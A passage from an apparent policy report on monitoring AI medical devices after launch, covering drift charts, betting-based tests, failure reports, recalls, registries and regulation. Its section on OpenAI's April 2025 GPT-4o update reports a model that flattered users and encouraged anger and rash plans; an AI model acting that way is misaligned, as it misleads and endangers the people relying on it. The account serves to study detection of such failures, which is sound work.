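A cumulative sum chart will eventually give a false alarm. That is acceptable if an alarm only leads to a closer look. If a regulator would suspend the tool because of an alarm, a test with a fixed limit on false alarms over its whole life would be more suitable.

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on every graded reply that the error rate has risen to 4%. A serious error doubles the gambler's money, because 0.04/0.02 = 2, and a correct reply multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, a loss of about 2%. If the true rate is still 2%, the bets are fair, since the average multiplier is

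0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1

A theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939 shows that a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The regulator can therefore check the gambler's money after every reply, for as long as the tool is in use, and raise an alarm at $20. The risk of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

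The logarithms of the two multipliers are 0.693 and −0.0206, the same steps as in the cumulative sum chart, but the gambler's losses have no floor. After 5,000 graded replies at the normal error rate, the gambler has almost nothing left and would need about 4,400 more replies at the doubled rate to reach $20.

One solution is to start a new bet every quarter and divide the 5% risk among the bets. Over five years, that makes 20 bets, each with an alarm level of $400. If the error rate had doubled by the start of a quarter, the bet would take about 790 graded replies to detect it. This is nearly twice as long as with the cumulative sum chart, but the guarantee is stronger. A quiet hospital would not grade that many replies in a quarter, so it would need longer bets or more grading.

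### How the charts perform on medical images

FDA scientists have tested control charts mainly on images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) simulated a clinic that processes 100 CT images a day. In the first month, at most 1% of the images showed the body from the wrong angle for the model. In the second month, 3–5% did. A cumulative sum chart raised an alarm two days after the change. A basic control chart crossed its limit once, a week after the change, and then returned to normal, so staff might have dismissed it as a fluke.

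The team also mixed children's chest X-rays into a stream of adult ones. The chart detected the change quickly but had already given several false alarms, partly because some of the older children's images look like adults'. All these tests used real images in an artificial order, with a sudden change on a known day. They also monitored only the inputs, so they show how fast a hospital could notice unsuitable images but not wrong diagnoses.

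In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) monitored the output of an AI model for mammograms rather than its inputs, tracking how often it gave a negative result. If that rate moved by 1.5 standard deviations, a monitoring chart detected the change in five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. They recommend around 40 scans a day to keep the daily rate reasonably steady.

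The size of the change matters when applying this result elsewhere. For a tool with a 2% error rate and 40 graded replies a day, one standard deviation of the daily rate is about 2.2 percentage points, so a shift of 1.5 standard deviations would raise the error rate to 5.3%. Detecting such a large jump in five days is a good result, but a regulator with a 3% ceiling also needs to detect smaller ones.

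*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) monitored two commercial chest X-ray tools without using labels, which are correct answers supplied by experts or later events. The project ran the tools on stored images at two large British NHS trusts. For each finding, such as a collapsed lung, a risk-adjusted cumulative sum chart compared the tool's results with those expected from the patients' age and sex. This adjustment prevents an alarm when a ward simply admits older patients. Results for most findings stayed stable, and most of the unusual images had quality problems that staff could fix.

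The project also tracked whether staff accepted the tools' results over ten sessions in three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. The team interprets the rise as growing automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without enough checking, but staff may instead have been learning when to trust the tool. The study could not separate these explanations because it had no independent answers to compare with, and it included only four staff members at each trust.

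The project also lost the second trust's raw monitoring data, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the team had not yet extracted it. The results on inputs and outputs therefore cover only one trust. A regulator investigating an old alarm could also find that the data had been deleted. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

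When labels are scarce, one way to estimate accuracy is to take the error rates measured at authorisation for each kind of input and apply them to the current mix of inputs. For the heart-failure tool, this method would predict the rise in the error rate from 3.2% to 5% as older patients join, without anyone grading new replies. However, it assumes that the error rate within each group hasn't changed, and a revised guideline or a new model can change it. Dolin and colleagues warn that monitors usually can't verify this kind of assumption without a separate test.

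Another method estimates a model's accuracy from its own confidence. If the model is well calibrated, answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, so its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy. But calibration can drift too, as it did in the kidney injury models. The method is even harder to use with a language model, because the probability of the next word reflects how likely that wording is, and a fluent sentence with the wrong dose can have a high probability.

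An AI grader's verdict is one kind of substitute label, and a monitor can also use others. Dolin and colleagues list billing codes, laboratory results and early outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days as a stand-in for readmission within 90. All of these labels can become less accurate over time. If a monitor relied on them alone, a change in how a hospital writes its bills might look like a problem with the device. Experts therefore still need to recheck a random sample, as they do with AI graders.

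### Labels that arrive late

Some labels don't exist until months after the tool has given its answer. Suppose the label for a reply is whether the patient went to hospital within 90 days. The busy hospital in the example collects 500 cases in two weeks, then waits another 13 weeks for the last results, so it needs about 15 weeks in all. The quiet hospital's total grows from 25 weeks to 38. Collecting cases faster would help the quiet hospital a lot but the busy one only a little, because the busy hospital spends most of its time waiting for results. It needs a label that is available sooner.

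Late labels can also create a false trend. A patient who goes to hospital on day three counts as a bad outcome on day three, but one who stays well doesn't count as a good outcome until day 90. If the monitor includes each result as soon as it arrives, the results for the newest patients will be almost all bad. Leaving every patient out of the calculation until their 90 days have passed, even if the result is already known, removes this distortion but delays the chart.

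Because of this delay, monitoring outcomes works best for slow changes. Guan and colleagues describe models that predict deaths in hospital and remained effective for more than a year before gradually declining. A 15-week delay is tolerable for such a model, but not for the medication tool if its supplier can replace the foundation model overnight.

### When the tool changes the outcome it predicts

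When clinicians act on a model's warnings, they can make the model look less accurate. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital within a month, and 40 of them would do so without extra care. Clinicians book follow-up appointments for all 100 and prevent half of the returns, so only 20 patients come back. The share of correct warnings appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, although the model was just as accurate as before and its warnings helped patients stay out of hospital.

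The distortion also changes over time as clinicians' trust in the model changes. If they ignore the model in the first month and follow it closely by the sixth, its measured accuracy falls even though the model has not changed. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which too much trust in a model could also delay the detection of a real decline. The team, which included FDA scientists, also applied its monitoring charts to a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery, using data from the COVID-19 pandemic.

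One remedy is to decide at random who gets the extra care. If one flagged patient in five went without a follow-up appointment, each of those patients would count as five in the calculation, as in a weighted audit. Withholding care at random may be acceptable for an optional appointment, but few ethics committees would allow it for antibiotics in suspected sepsis. The alternative is to estimate from past records how likely each patient was to get the extra care, and weight the results accordingly. This requires the records to contain everything that influenced the clinicians' choice. It also fails if every flagged patient gets the extra care, because there is nobody to compare them with.

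Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several cumulative sum charts in simulations of a readmission model. The chart that ignored clinicians' actions was the fastest to give an alarm in some settings and among the slowest in others. Its early alarms were partly accidental, because measured accuracy fell as soon as the model went into use. The best of the charts that adjusted for clinicians' actions checked for groups of patients whose predicted risk was too extreme given the care they had received, instead of tracking average accuracy. It detected problems sooner, but its results are harder to explain to a hospital board than a fall in accuracy.

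The harm recorded for the medication tool also depends on whether people check its answers. A patient who gets a wrong dose from the tool may ask a pharmacist, who corrects it, so no harm appears in the records. If patients stop checking, as the nurses did with the heart-failure tool, hospital stays will rise even if the tool's error rate stays the same. The increase would be a safety problem, but retraining the model might not solve it. By contrast, expert grades of the tool's replies don't depend on what the patient does next.

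### A two-stage proposal for predictive models

Dolin and colleagues propose combining signals that are easy to collect with signals that take more work. The monitor first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than the margin τ. It then looks for the groups of patients affected, so that experts can concentrate on labelling cases from those groups and developers can correct the model. They also suggest testing whether errors have moved from one kind of patient to another, because average performance can stay the same when this happens.

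Like the nightly test for a changed model, the first stage saves expert time but can miss a dangerous fault. Dolin and colleagues include a test for whether the correct answers have changed, but it needs labels. If a hospital tested only its inputs in the first stage, a change in guidelines would never trigger the second. It would be safer to grade a small random sample continuously and a larger one after an alarm.

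Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet cover generative tools. The gaps they list include drift in prompts, random variation in outputs, hallucinations, and feedback between a generator and the systems that use its text. They also note that embeddings with many dimensions need larger samples, and text embeddings commonly have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

### Monitoring free text

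Free text is hard to monitor mainly because nobody knows in advance what will change. A chart of reply length, for example, will miss a shift in tone or doses. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what to look for as the data arrive. Choosing a measure after looking at the data would normally invalidate a test, so the monitor fixes its guess before each new text arrives, just as a gambler bets before seeing the outcome.

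The monitor needs a calibration set, a sample of texts from before any change. At each step, it uses earlier texts to choose a scoring function *f* that should be higher if something has changed. When the next text *X* arrives, the return on the bet is

*r* = *f*(*X*) − average of *f* over the calibration set

The monitor then updates its total winnings *M*, where λ is the size of the bet:

*M* (new) = (1 + *M* (old)) × (1 + λ*r*)

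The monitor adds the extra 1 at every step as a new stake, so that a long period without drift doesn't leave it with nothing to bet. With an alarm level of 1,000, the monitor should run for at least 1,000 texts on average before a false alarm if there is no real change.

Suppose the monitor tests whether the medication tool has started to send more patients to a doctor. A reply scores 1 if it refers the patient to a doctor and 0 if it doesn't, and the calibration average is 0.3. With λ at 0.5, each referral multiplies the money by 1.35, and any other reply multiplies it by 0.85. If the true share of referrals is still 30%, the average multiplier is 1. If the share has risen to 60%, the money grows quickly, and the alarm sounds within about 60 replies without anyone having to grade them.

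Zhou and colleagues tried two main ways to choose the score. One trains a simple classifier on embeddings to distinguish recent texts from earlier ones. The other uses a language model to generate yes-or-no questions that might separate them. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The language model soon generated a question about whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere, and this monitor detected the change faster than the others that had no advance information about it. It was also faster than a monitor that the researchers had set up in advance to track mentions of ambiance, because the example sentences they wrote for that monitor matched the real shift poorly.

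The researchers then used draft notes from an AI scribe, software that writes up a patient's visit, at the University of California, San Francisco. The supplier had updated the scribe's model, and the streams drew on notes from the 60 days before and after the update and on the clinicians' edits. The adaptive monitors were again much faster than the fixed ones. This time the embeddings did better than the suggested questions, probably because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. But the questions were more useful to the hospital's AI team because they showed what had changed. Clinicians were making fewer edits to reorganise the notes and remove unnecessary text.

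The update had therefore probably improved the scribe. Many rheumatologists said the new notes were better organised and more precise about medicines. A rule that automatically withdrew the product after any alarm would have removed a better version. The test was retrospective and covered one known update in one department, so it doesn't show how many alarms a hospital would have to investigate in a normal year.

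The limit on false alarms strictly holds only as the calibration set becomes very large. It held in the researchers' experiments with 30 texts, but that is a small sample for estimating how often a feature normally occurs. If the true share of replies that refer patients to a doctor is 30%, a sample of 30 could easily put it at 20% or 40%. A hospital with thousands of old notes therefore has good reason to use more than 30.

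For the medication tool, such a monitor could check every reply and trigger an expert audit whenever it raised an alarm. It would probably detect an unannounced change of model, but would be much less likely to detect that the tool had begun to write "50 mg" where it should write "5 mg", because the two replies would be nearly identical as text.

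## What failure reports and registries reveal

A drift monitor might miss a reply that gives a dose as "50 mg" instead of "5 mg", but a patient who takes the higher dose may end up in hospital, where someone can report the error. Regulators have relied on such reports for decades. The reports are good evidence that a particular failure can happen, but poor evidence of how often it does.

### How a failure becomes a report

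Under US rules, a device maker must tell the FDA when it learns that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The maker usually has 30 days. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients.

The overdose reaches the FDA only if someone notices that the dose was wrong, connects it to the medication tool, and files a report. If the patient is 84 and faints, the hospital may put it down to age. Connecting the dose to the tool is difficult if the patient doesn't mention having used it. And a doctor who has already treated the patient has little reason to spend half an hour on a form.

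A few made-up percentages show how many failures can disappear on the way. If people notice 5% of the medication tool's 20,000 serious errors a month, trace a fifth of the ones they notice to the tool, and report a tenth of those, the FDA receives 20,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 reports. More generally,

reports = uses × error rate × share of errors reported

The FDA knows only how many reports it receives, so it can't tell whether a rise from 20 to 40 reflects more errors, more use or more reporting. The maker could supply the number of uses, but the FDA still wouldn't know what share of errors people report. A random audit could estimate that share for one quarter, but the share might be quite different in the next.

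Some failures never count as reportable events. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a certain disease. If only 30 of them have it, the device is badly wrong. But none of the 70 healthy patients received a clearly false answer, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of health. The fault is visible only across the whole group, but the reporting system deals with one patient at a time. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless without reporting it.

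### Two products with most of the reports

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, for AI devices. They linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, or little more than one report per device.

Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. The paper also states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports. That conflicts with its breakdown by product type, in which the four largest types account for only 82%. Even if the lower figure is right, the reports contain very little information about hundreds of other devices.

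A product can have many reports without being dangerous, since its maker may be unusually conscientious about reporting or it may have far more users than other products. Many of the glucose meter reports described user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but according to both, it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

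The reports also leave out basic facts, and those on AI devices leave out more than most:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Dates and locations matter in failure reports about a product that can change. If the medication tool's supplier replaced its model on 3 March, an investigator would want to know whether the bad replies began that day. Without a location, the investigator can't tell whether the fault affects one hospital or all of them.

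The categories are also unreliable. The database recorded two deaths among the 943 reports, both in users of the glucose meter, but nothing in the reports suggested that the meter had caused either. In another case, a heart analysis service missed a patient's disease, and the database listed an injury. The company traced the error to a human analyst, not to its software.

### Recalls of AI devices

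A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report is, because the maker has accepted that something needs fixing. A recall doesn't always take a product off the market, since the maker can often correct the fault without taking the device back.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked for recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports their finding that 60 of these devices had a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. According to TechTarget, diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls.

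*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a slightly different list and found that makers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Both studies probably understate the typical time to recall, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. Still, a fault that appears within months is more likely to be one that testing missed than the result of slow drift.

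Ren and colleagues also checked whether each device had appeared in MAUDE or in safety notices from 18 European countries. Makers recalled 21 (27%) of the 77 devices that had appeared in either source, and 22 (2.7%) of the 826 that had not. A report is therefore a useful warning, although the comparison doesn't establish that the reports came before the recalls. The absence of reports is much less informative, since just over half of the recalled devices had none in either source.

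*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of 691 devices had adverse event reports and 5.8% had recalls. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. This could mean that AI devices are safer, or that people are worse at noticing their failures. A wrong output can look exactly like a right one, which makes it harder to notice than a cracked implant.

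Recall figures are likely to be even less informative for generative products. In Ren's data, makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Part of the difference may come from how makers label their repairs. The American Hospital Association notes that Lee's study left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls. The medication tool's maker, for example, could correct a dangerous prompt in an afternoon and record the change as routine maintenance.

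Without knowing how often each device is used, it is also hard to say who is to blame. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in Lee's study but had 91.8% of the recalls. Investors may push these companies to launch too early, as the researchers suggest, but large companies also tend to sell to more hospitals, which would produce more recalls even if their devices were equally good.

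### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

AI companies have published much more detailed accounts of failures in their general-purpose models. A medical device built on one of these models could have had the same fault, though the models themselves were not medical devices.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and also encouraged their anger and rash plans. OpenAI explained the failure a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

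The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Makers are asked to consider this kind of interaction in a change control plan, and it is hard to predict from tests of one change at a time.

OpenAI's usual tests gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the positive results. It later said that the release was the wrong decision.

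Users noticed the change almost immediately, and by Sunday 27 April their feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted less than a week. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, but it did not publish how many conversations were affected.

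The user trial is the most worrying part for medicine because it measured whether people liked the replies. A patient who dislikes a tablet may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that says stopping is fine. If the medication tool's maker relied on ratings and complaints, it could mistake this fault for an improvement.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

The GPT-4o fault came from training. In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models got worse although their parameters hadn't changed. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models.

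| Fault | Began | What users received | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and errors in code | 2 September |
| Faulty selection of the next word | 25 August | Lower-quality text, mainly from Claude Haiku 3.5 | From 4 September |

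The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, which went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the error much more common, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

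The faulty word selection came from a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. To choose each word quickly, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely candidates, and the bug sometimes made this method drop the most likely word. Whether the bug appeared depended on details such as how many requests the chip was processing together.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but the number of complaints looked normal until late in the month, when the company started to investigate. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The three faults overlapped and affected different users in different ways, so the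 complaints didn't point to a single cause.

An average error rate would not have helped much. Suppose the same misrouting hit the medication tool and doubled the serious error rate in the affected replies from 2% to 4%. With 0.8% of replies misrouted, the overall rate would rise from 2% to 2.016%. Even in the worst hour it would reach only 2.32%, still under the 3% ceiling. But the harm would fall unevenly, because in Claude's case someone whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too.

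Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and running them continuously on the systems that serve its customers. The maker of a medical device similarly can't rely on testing a separate copy of the model, because the servers that patients use may have faults that the copy doesn't.

### A similar case in 2026

Anthropic published another account on 23 April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the causes were changes to the product around the model:

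- On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning that the model did before answering, to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The company fixed this on 10 April.
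- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short. This made the model worse at coding, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only when it ran a wider set during its investigation. The bug had also passed code reviews and automated tests. As in 2025, the changes affected different users at different times, so the decline looked general and inconsistent. Anthropic did not publish how many people were affected.

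In all these cases, users' complaints played an important part, but the companies needed detailed internal records to find the cause. A regulator with only the complaints could not have found it. Babic and colleagues propose that makers of AI devices tell the FDA, as often as every three months, about substantial changes to a device's training data or conditions of use. This would help investigators connect a jump in failure reports with a change. To catch faults like Claude's, the makers' updates would also need to cover prompts and server settings, and a quarterly update would have arrived after most of those faults were over.

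### Who would hold the data

Several organisations are building systems that could give regulators more complete information about deployed AI models. The systems differ mainly in whether they record only failures or ordinary use as well.

| System | Who holds the data | Number of uses | Generative tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | The FDA, largely in public | Unknown | Only if they are devices |
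| ECRI's reporting network | ECRI, in confidence | Unknown | Yes, including scribes and chatbots |
| ECRI's project for the FDA | ECRI, with public dashboards planned | Known only if hospitals supply it | Only if they are authorised devices |
| Assess-AI radiology registry | The American College of Radiology | Known for exams that sites submit | Mainly image analysis |
| EU and UK device reporting | Makers and national regulators | Makers' estimates for many devices | Only if they are devices |

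### ECRI's two projects

ECRI is an American non-profit that tests medical devices and investigates their failures. It has run a confidential network for reporting problems since 1972, and extended the network to AI in August 2026, according to *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026). Its engineers and clinical specialists follow up each report with the hospital that sent it. If a fault could affect others, ECRI warns hospitals, makers and regulators.

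The network's main advantage is that it accepts reports on tools the FDA doesn't regulate. Many hospitals use AI scribes, for example, which makers generally sell without FDA authorisation. More tools may fall outside FDA regulation. HIT Consultant describes ECRI's concern that proposed laws would exempt some software that advises clinicians, which would also leave fewer makers with a duty to report.

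ECRI surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety and compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they thought was wrong or misleading. Only 9% confirmed that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care, and 35% were unsure. These percentages count leaders rather than outputs, so they can't be read as an error rate. If over a third of these leaders don't know whether an AI error has affected care, a reporting network will miss many such errors.

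ECRI's other project should also collect data on ordinary use. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the contract at a conference in November. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he named no participating hospitals and gave no timetable or contract value.

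ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and analyse 12 months of their data, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). If the 12 months begin only when recruitment ends, the full results can't appear before spring 2028. The project will also test selected devices in ECRI's laboratory and publish its findings on a website with performance dashboards, the Taiwanese journalist 康 (2026) reports in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*.

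The dashboards will show error rates only if hospitals supply the total number of uses and someone checks a sample of those that seemed successful. The hospitals that volunteer may also manage AI better than others. The project covers authorised devices, few if any of which are generative, so it will probably reveal little about chatbots at first.

Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide in advance who may take an AI device out of use, which is easy to overlook when planning a reporting system. A nurse's report of a dangerous reply at night does little good if nobody on duty is allowed to switch the tool off.

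### Registries and accreditation in radiology

Radiology departments store their images and reports electronically, which makes it easier to compare an AI tool's findings with a radiologist's. The American College of Radiology does this in a registry called Assess-AI. Participating sites submit the AI's results and the radiologists' reports, and software extracts the findings from each report. The registry calculates how often the AI and the radiologists agree, and each site can compare its figures with other sites'.

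Because the registry receives successful cases as well as failures, its users can calculate a rate, which they can't do with MAUDE. If an AI tool flags bleeding in 60 of 1,000 scans and the radiologist agrees in 45, a quarter of the alerts were probably false. The site can also plot the monthly figures on a control chart. Details such as the scanner's make and the patient's age help staff find the source of a drop in agreement.

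Radiologists can agree with the AI when it is wrong. If they see the AI's answer first, anchoring will raise the rate of agreement. They can also miss the same tumour as the AI, and the mistake would then appear in the registry only after a later scan or a biopsy.

This method works best for tools that answer a narrow question, such as whether a scan shows bleeding. It is harder to apply to a generative tool that drafts the whole report, because the radiologist edits that draft. The final report is then no longer an independent answer, and the software has to distinguish edits that corrected an error from those that only changed the style.

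The college also runs ARCH-AI, a recognition scheme it launched in June 2024 for hospitals and imaging centres. Sites must keep an inventory of their AI tools, have a group that oversees them, test them before use and monitor them afterwards, including through Assess-AI. Such schemes assess whether a site has good procedures. They don't certify that a particular tool still works there, but they make it more likely that someone will notice if it stops working. Both the registry and the scheme are voluntary, so small sites without AI staff are probably the least likely to take part.

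### Reporting duties in Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. As in the United States, somebody first has to notice the incident and connect it to the device.

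European makers also have a duty, rather better suited to AI, to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents, even if no single incident would require a report. The maker must state in advance how it will detect such an increase and over what period. A regulator could therefore learn of a steady rise in slightly wrong doses from the medication tool before anyone was badly hurt, if the maker counted them properly.

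For all but the lowest-risk devices, makers must also write regular safety reports that include sales, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. These reports give assessors at least a rough number of uses. Outsiders have less access to the figures. Makers and authorities had to start using four modules of EUDAMED, the EU's device database, on 28 May 2026, but the module for incident reports was not one of them.

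The AI Act adds relatively little to the existing monitoring and reporting rules for medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, but makers of medical devices can do this as part of the monitoring they already carry out. The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, but for medical devices this covers only incidents that breach rules protecting fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. Physical harm will still be reported under the device rules. The Act's duties for medical devices start in August 2027, or a year later if the Commission's proposed delay is adopted.

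Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to record serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office, which gained powers to enforce this in August 2026. These reports could reveal a foundation model's failures even if no device maker noticed them. But an incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm such as death, serious injury or major damage to property. A month of slightly worse answers, like Claude's in 2025, would not obviously qualify, although it could seriously affect a device built on the model.

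Great Britain's new rules on monitoring devices after sale, which took effect on 16 June 2025, set similar reporting deadlines of 15, 10 and two days and also require makers to report worrying trends. Makers report to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and patients and clinicians can report problems through its Yellow Card scheme. The rules cover a generative tool if its intended purpose makes it a medical device. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance, AI scribes that use generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to qualify, so a faulty summary that American rules might not cover could be a reportable incident in an English clinic.

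## Whether monitoring can stand in for evidence before approval

Failure reports, drift monitors and audits gather evidence after patients have started using a product. If they worked well enough, a regulator might ask for less evidence beforehand. In Question 18 of its August 2026 discussion paper, quoted by Innolitics, the FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty regarding a GenAI-enabled device's benefit-risk profile" and rely more on monitoring after sale. Under that approach, the maker of the medication tool might launch it after benchmark tests alone, without a trial in patients, if it agreed to audit 1,590 replies every quarter.

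The idea that monitoring can stand in for evidence before approval is older than generative AI. *When FDA Can Accept Greater Premarket Uncertainty for Medical Devices* (Mulero, 2019) reports that in August 2019 the FDA finalised its guidance, *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals*. The guidance covers high-risk devices, De Novo requests and devices for rare conditions, but not the 510(k) route. CSPI, a consumer group, had urged the FDA to withdraw the draft or restrict it to breakthrough devices, because it thought approval standards were already too low. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2019) doubted that much would change, since reviewers might keep asking for large randomised trials. Lenz writes that in her firm's experience the device centre has been "reluctant to adopt this trade-off".

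### The argument for the trade

Innolitics makes the most detailed case for moving the burden of evidence from before launch to after it. A premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and the maker has to pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring covers the product patients actually use and can reveal failures nobody predicted. Innolitics concludes that the change would save companies money and give the FDA more evidence.

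The argument depends on four premises:

- Tests before launch can't cover all the ways people will use an open-ended product.
- Monitoring would detect the harm that those tests miss.
- It would do so early enough to prevent most of that harm.
- Somebody would then have the power, and the will, to stop it.

Innolitics also says that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. If so, the FDA would be giving up premarket evidence in return for monitoring that adds evidence only from less serious manufacturers. Innolitics has a commercial interest here, because it builds benchmarks and AI graders for device makers. It says it has been asking the FDA for this trade since 2024.

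### What tests before launch can still find

The premise about open-ended use is largely true, but it applies mainly to rare or unforeseen failures. A small test can find common faults. Suppose the medication tool gives a dangerous answer to 5% of dose questions. A test with 100 such questions has a 99% chance of revealing at least one dangerous answer. If the maker skips the test and a tenth of the tool's million monthly replies are about doses, patients will receive 5,000 dangerous answers in the first month.

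Some failures are also easier to see in a trial than in the tool's logs. In the British trial by Bean and colleagues, the models performed very well alone but did not help the people who used them. A clinician who audited the replies one by one might have found most of them acceptable and missed the problem. The trial used invented cases, so it put no patient at risk.

Benefit is particularly hard to measure through monitoring. An audit can show that 2% of the medication tool's replies contain a serious error, but not whether its users take their medicines more safely than people who call a pharmacist. That requires a comparison group, which is hard to find once everyone can use the tool. The maker could release the tool to clinics in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting, but would have to plan this before launch.

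Monitoring can most reasonably replace premarket evidence on questions that a feasible premarket study couldn't answer. Ruling out fatal errors at a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reviewed replies, and no test before launch can show how a tool will perform under next year's guidelines. A regulator could leave these questions to monitoring and still require proof before sale that the more common types of error occur at a low rate and that the tool has some benefit.

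### How long the harm would last

Monitoring can detect harm only if someone does it, and Dolin and colleagues note that few AI healthcare tools have a plan for it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to provide updates about their own devices. A regulator that accepted monitoring in place of evidence before approval would therefore need to require companies to demonstrate reliability with a sample size set in advance, not just to set up alerts for failures.

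Detection is also only part of the delay. For a fault that is present at launch,

extra errors = replies per day × extra error rate × (days to detect + days to respond)

At a million replies a month, a fault that adds one percentage point to the medication tool's error rate causes about 333 extra serious errors a day. Suppose monitoring detects the fault in two weeks:

| Time from alarm to repair | Extra serious errors in total |
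|---|---|
| 1 day | about 5,000 |
| 3 months | about 35,000 |
| 2 years | about 248,000 |

Detecting the fault in one week instead of two would prevent about 2,300 errors in every row. That is nearly half the total if the maker repairs the fault the next day, but less than 1% if the dispute lasts two years. Much of the research on monitoring is about faster detection, but fixing faults sooner once they are detected could prevent far more errors.

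A regulator can also reduce the harm by limiting how many people use a new tool. If the medication tool sent only 10,000 replies a month at first, the same fault would cause 100 extra serious errors a month instead of 10,000. Utah's prescription pilot limits its first two phases in this way. But a small launch produces less data, so rare faults would take longer to appear.

### How earlier promises turned out

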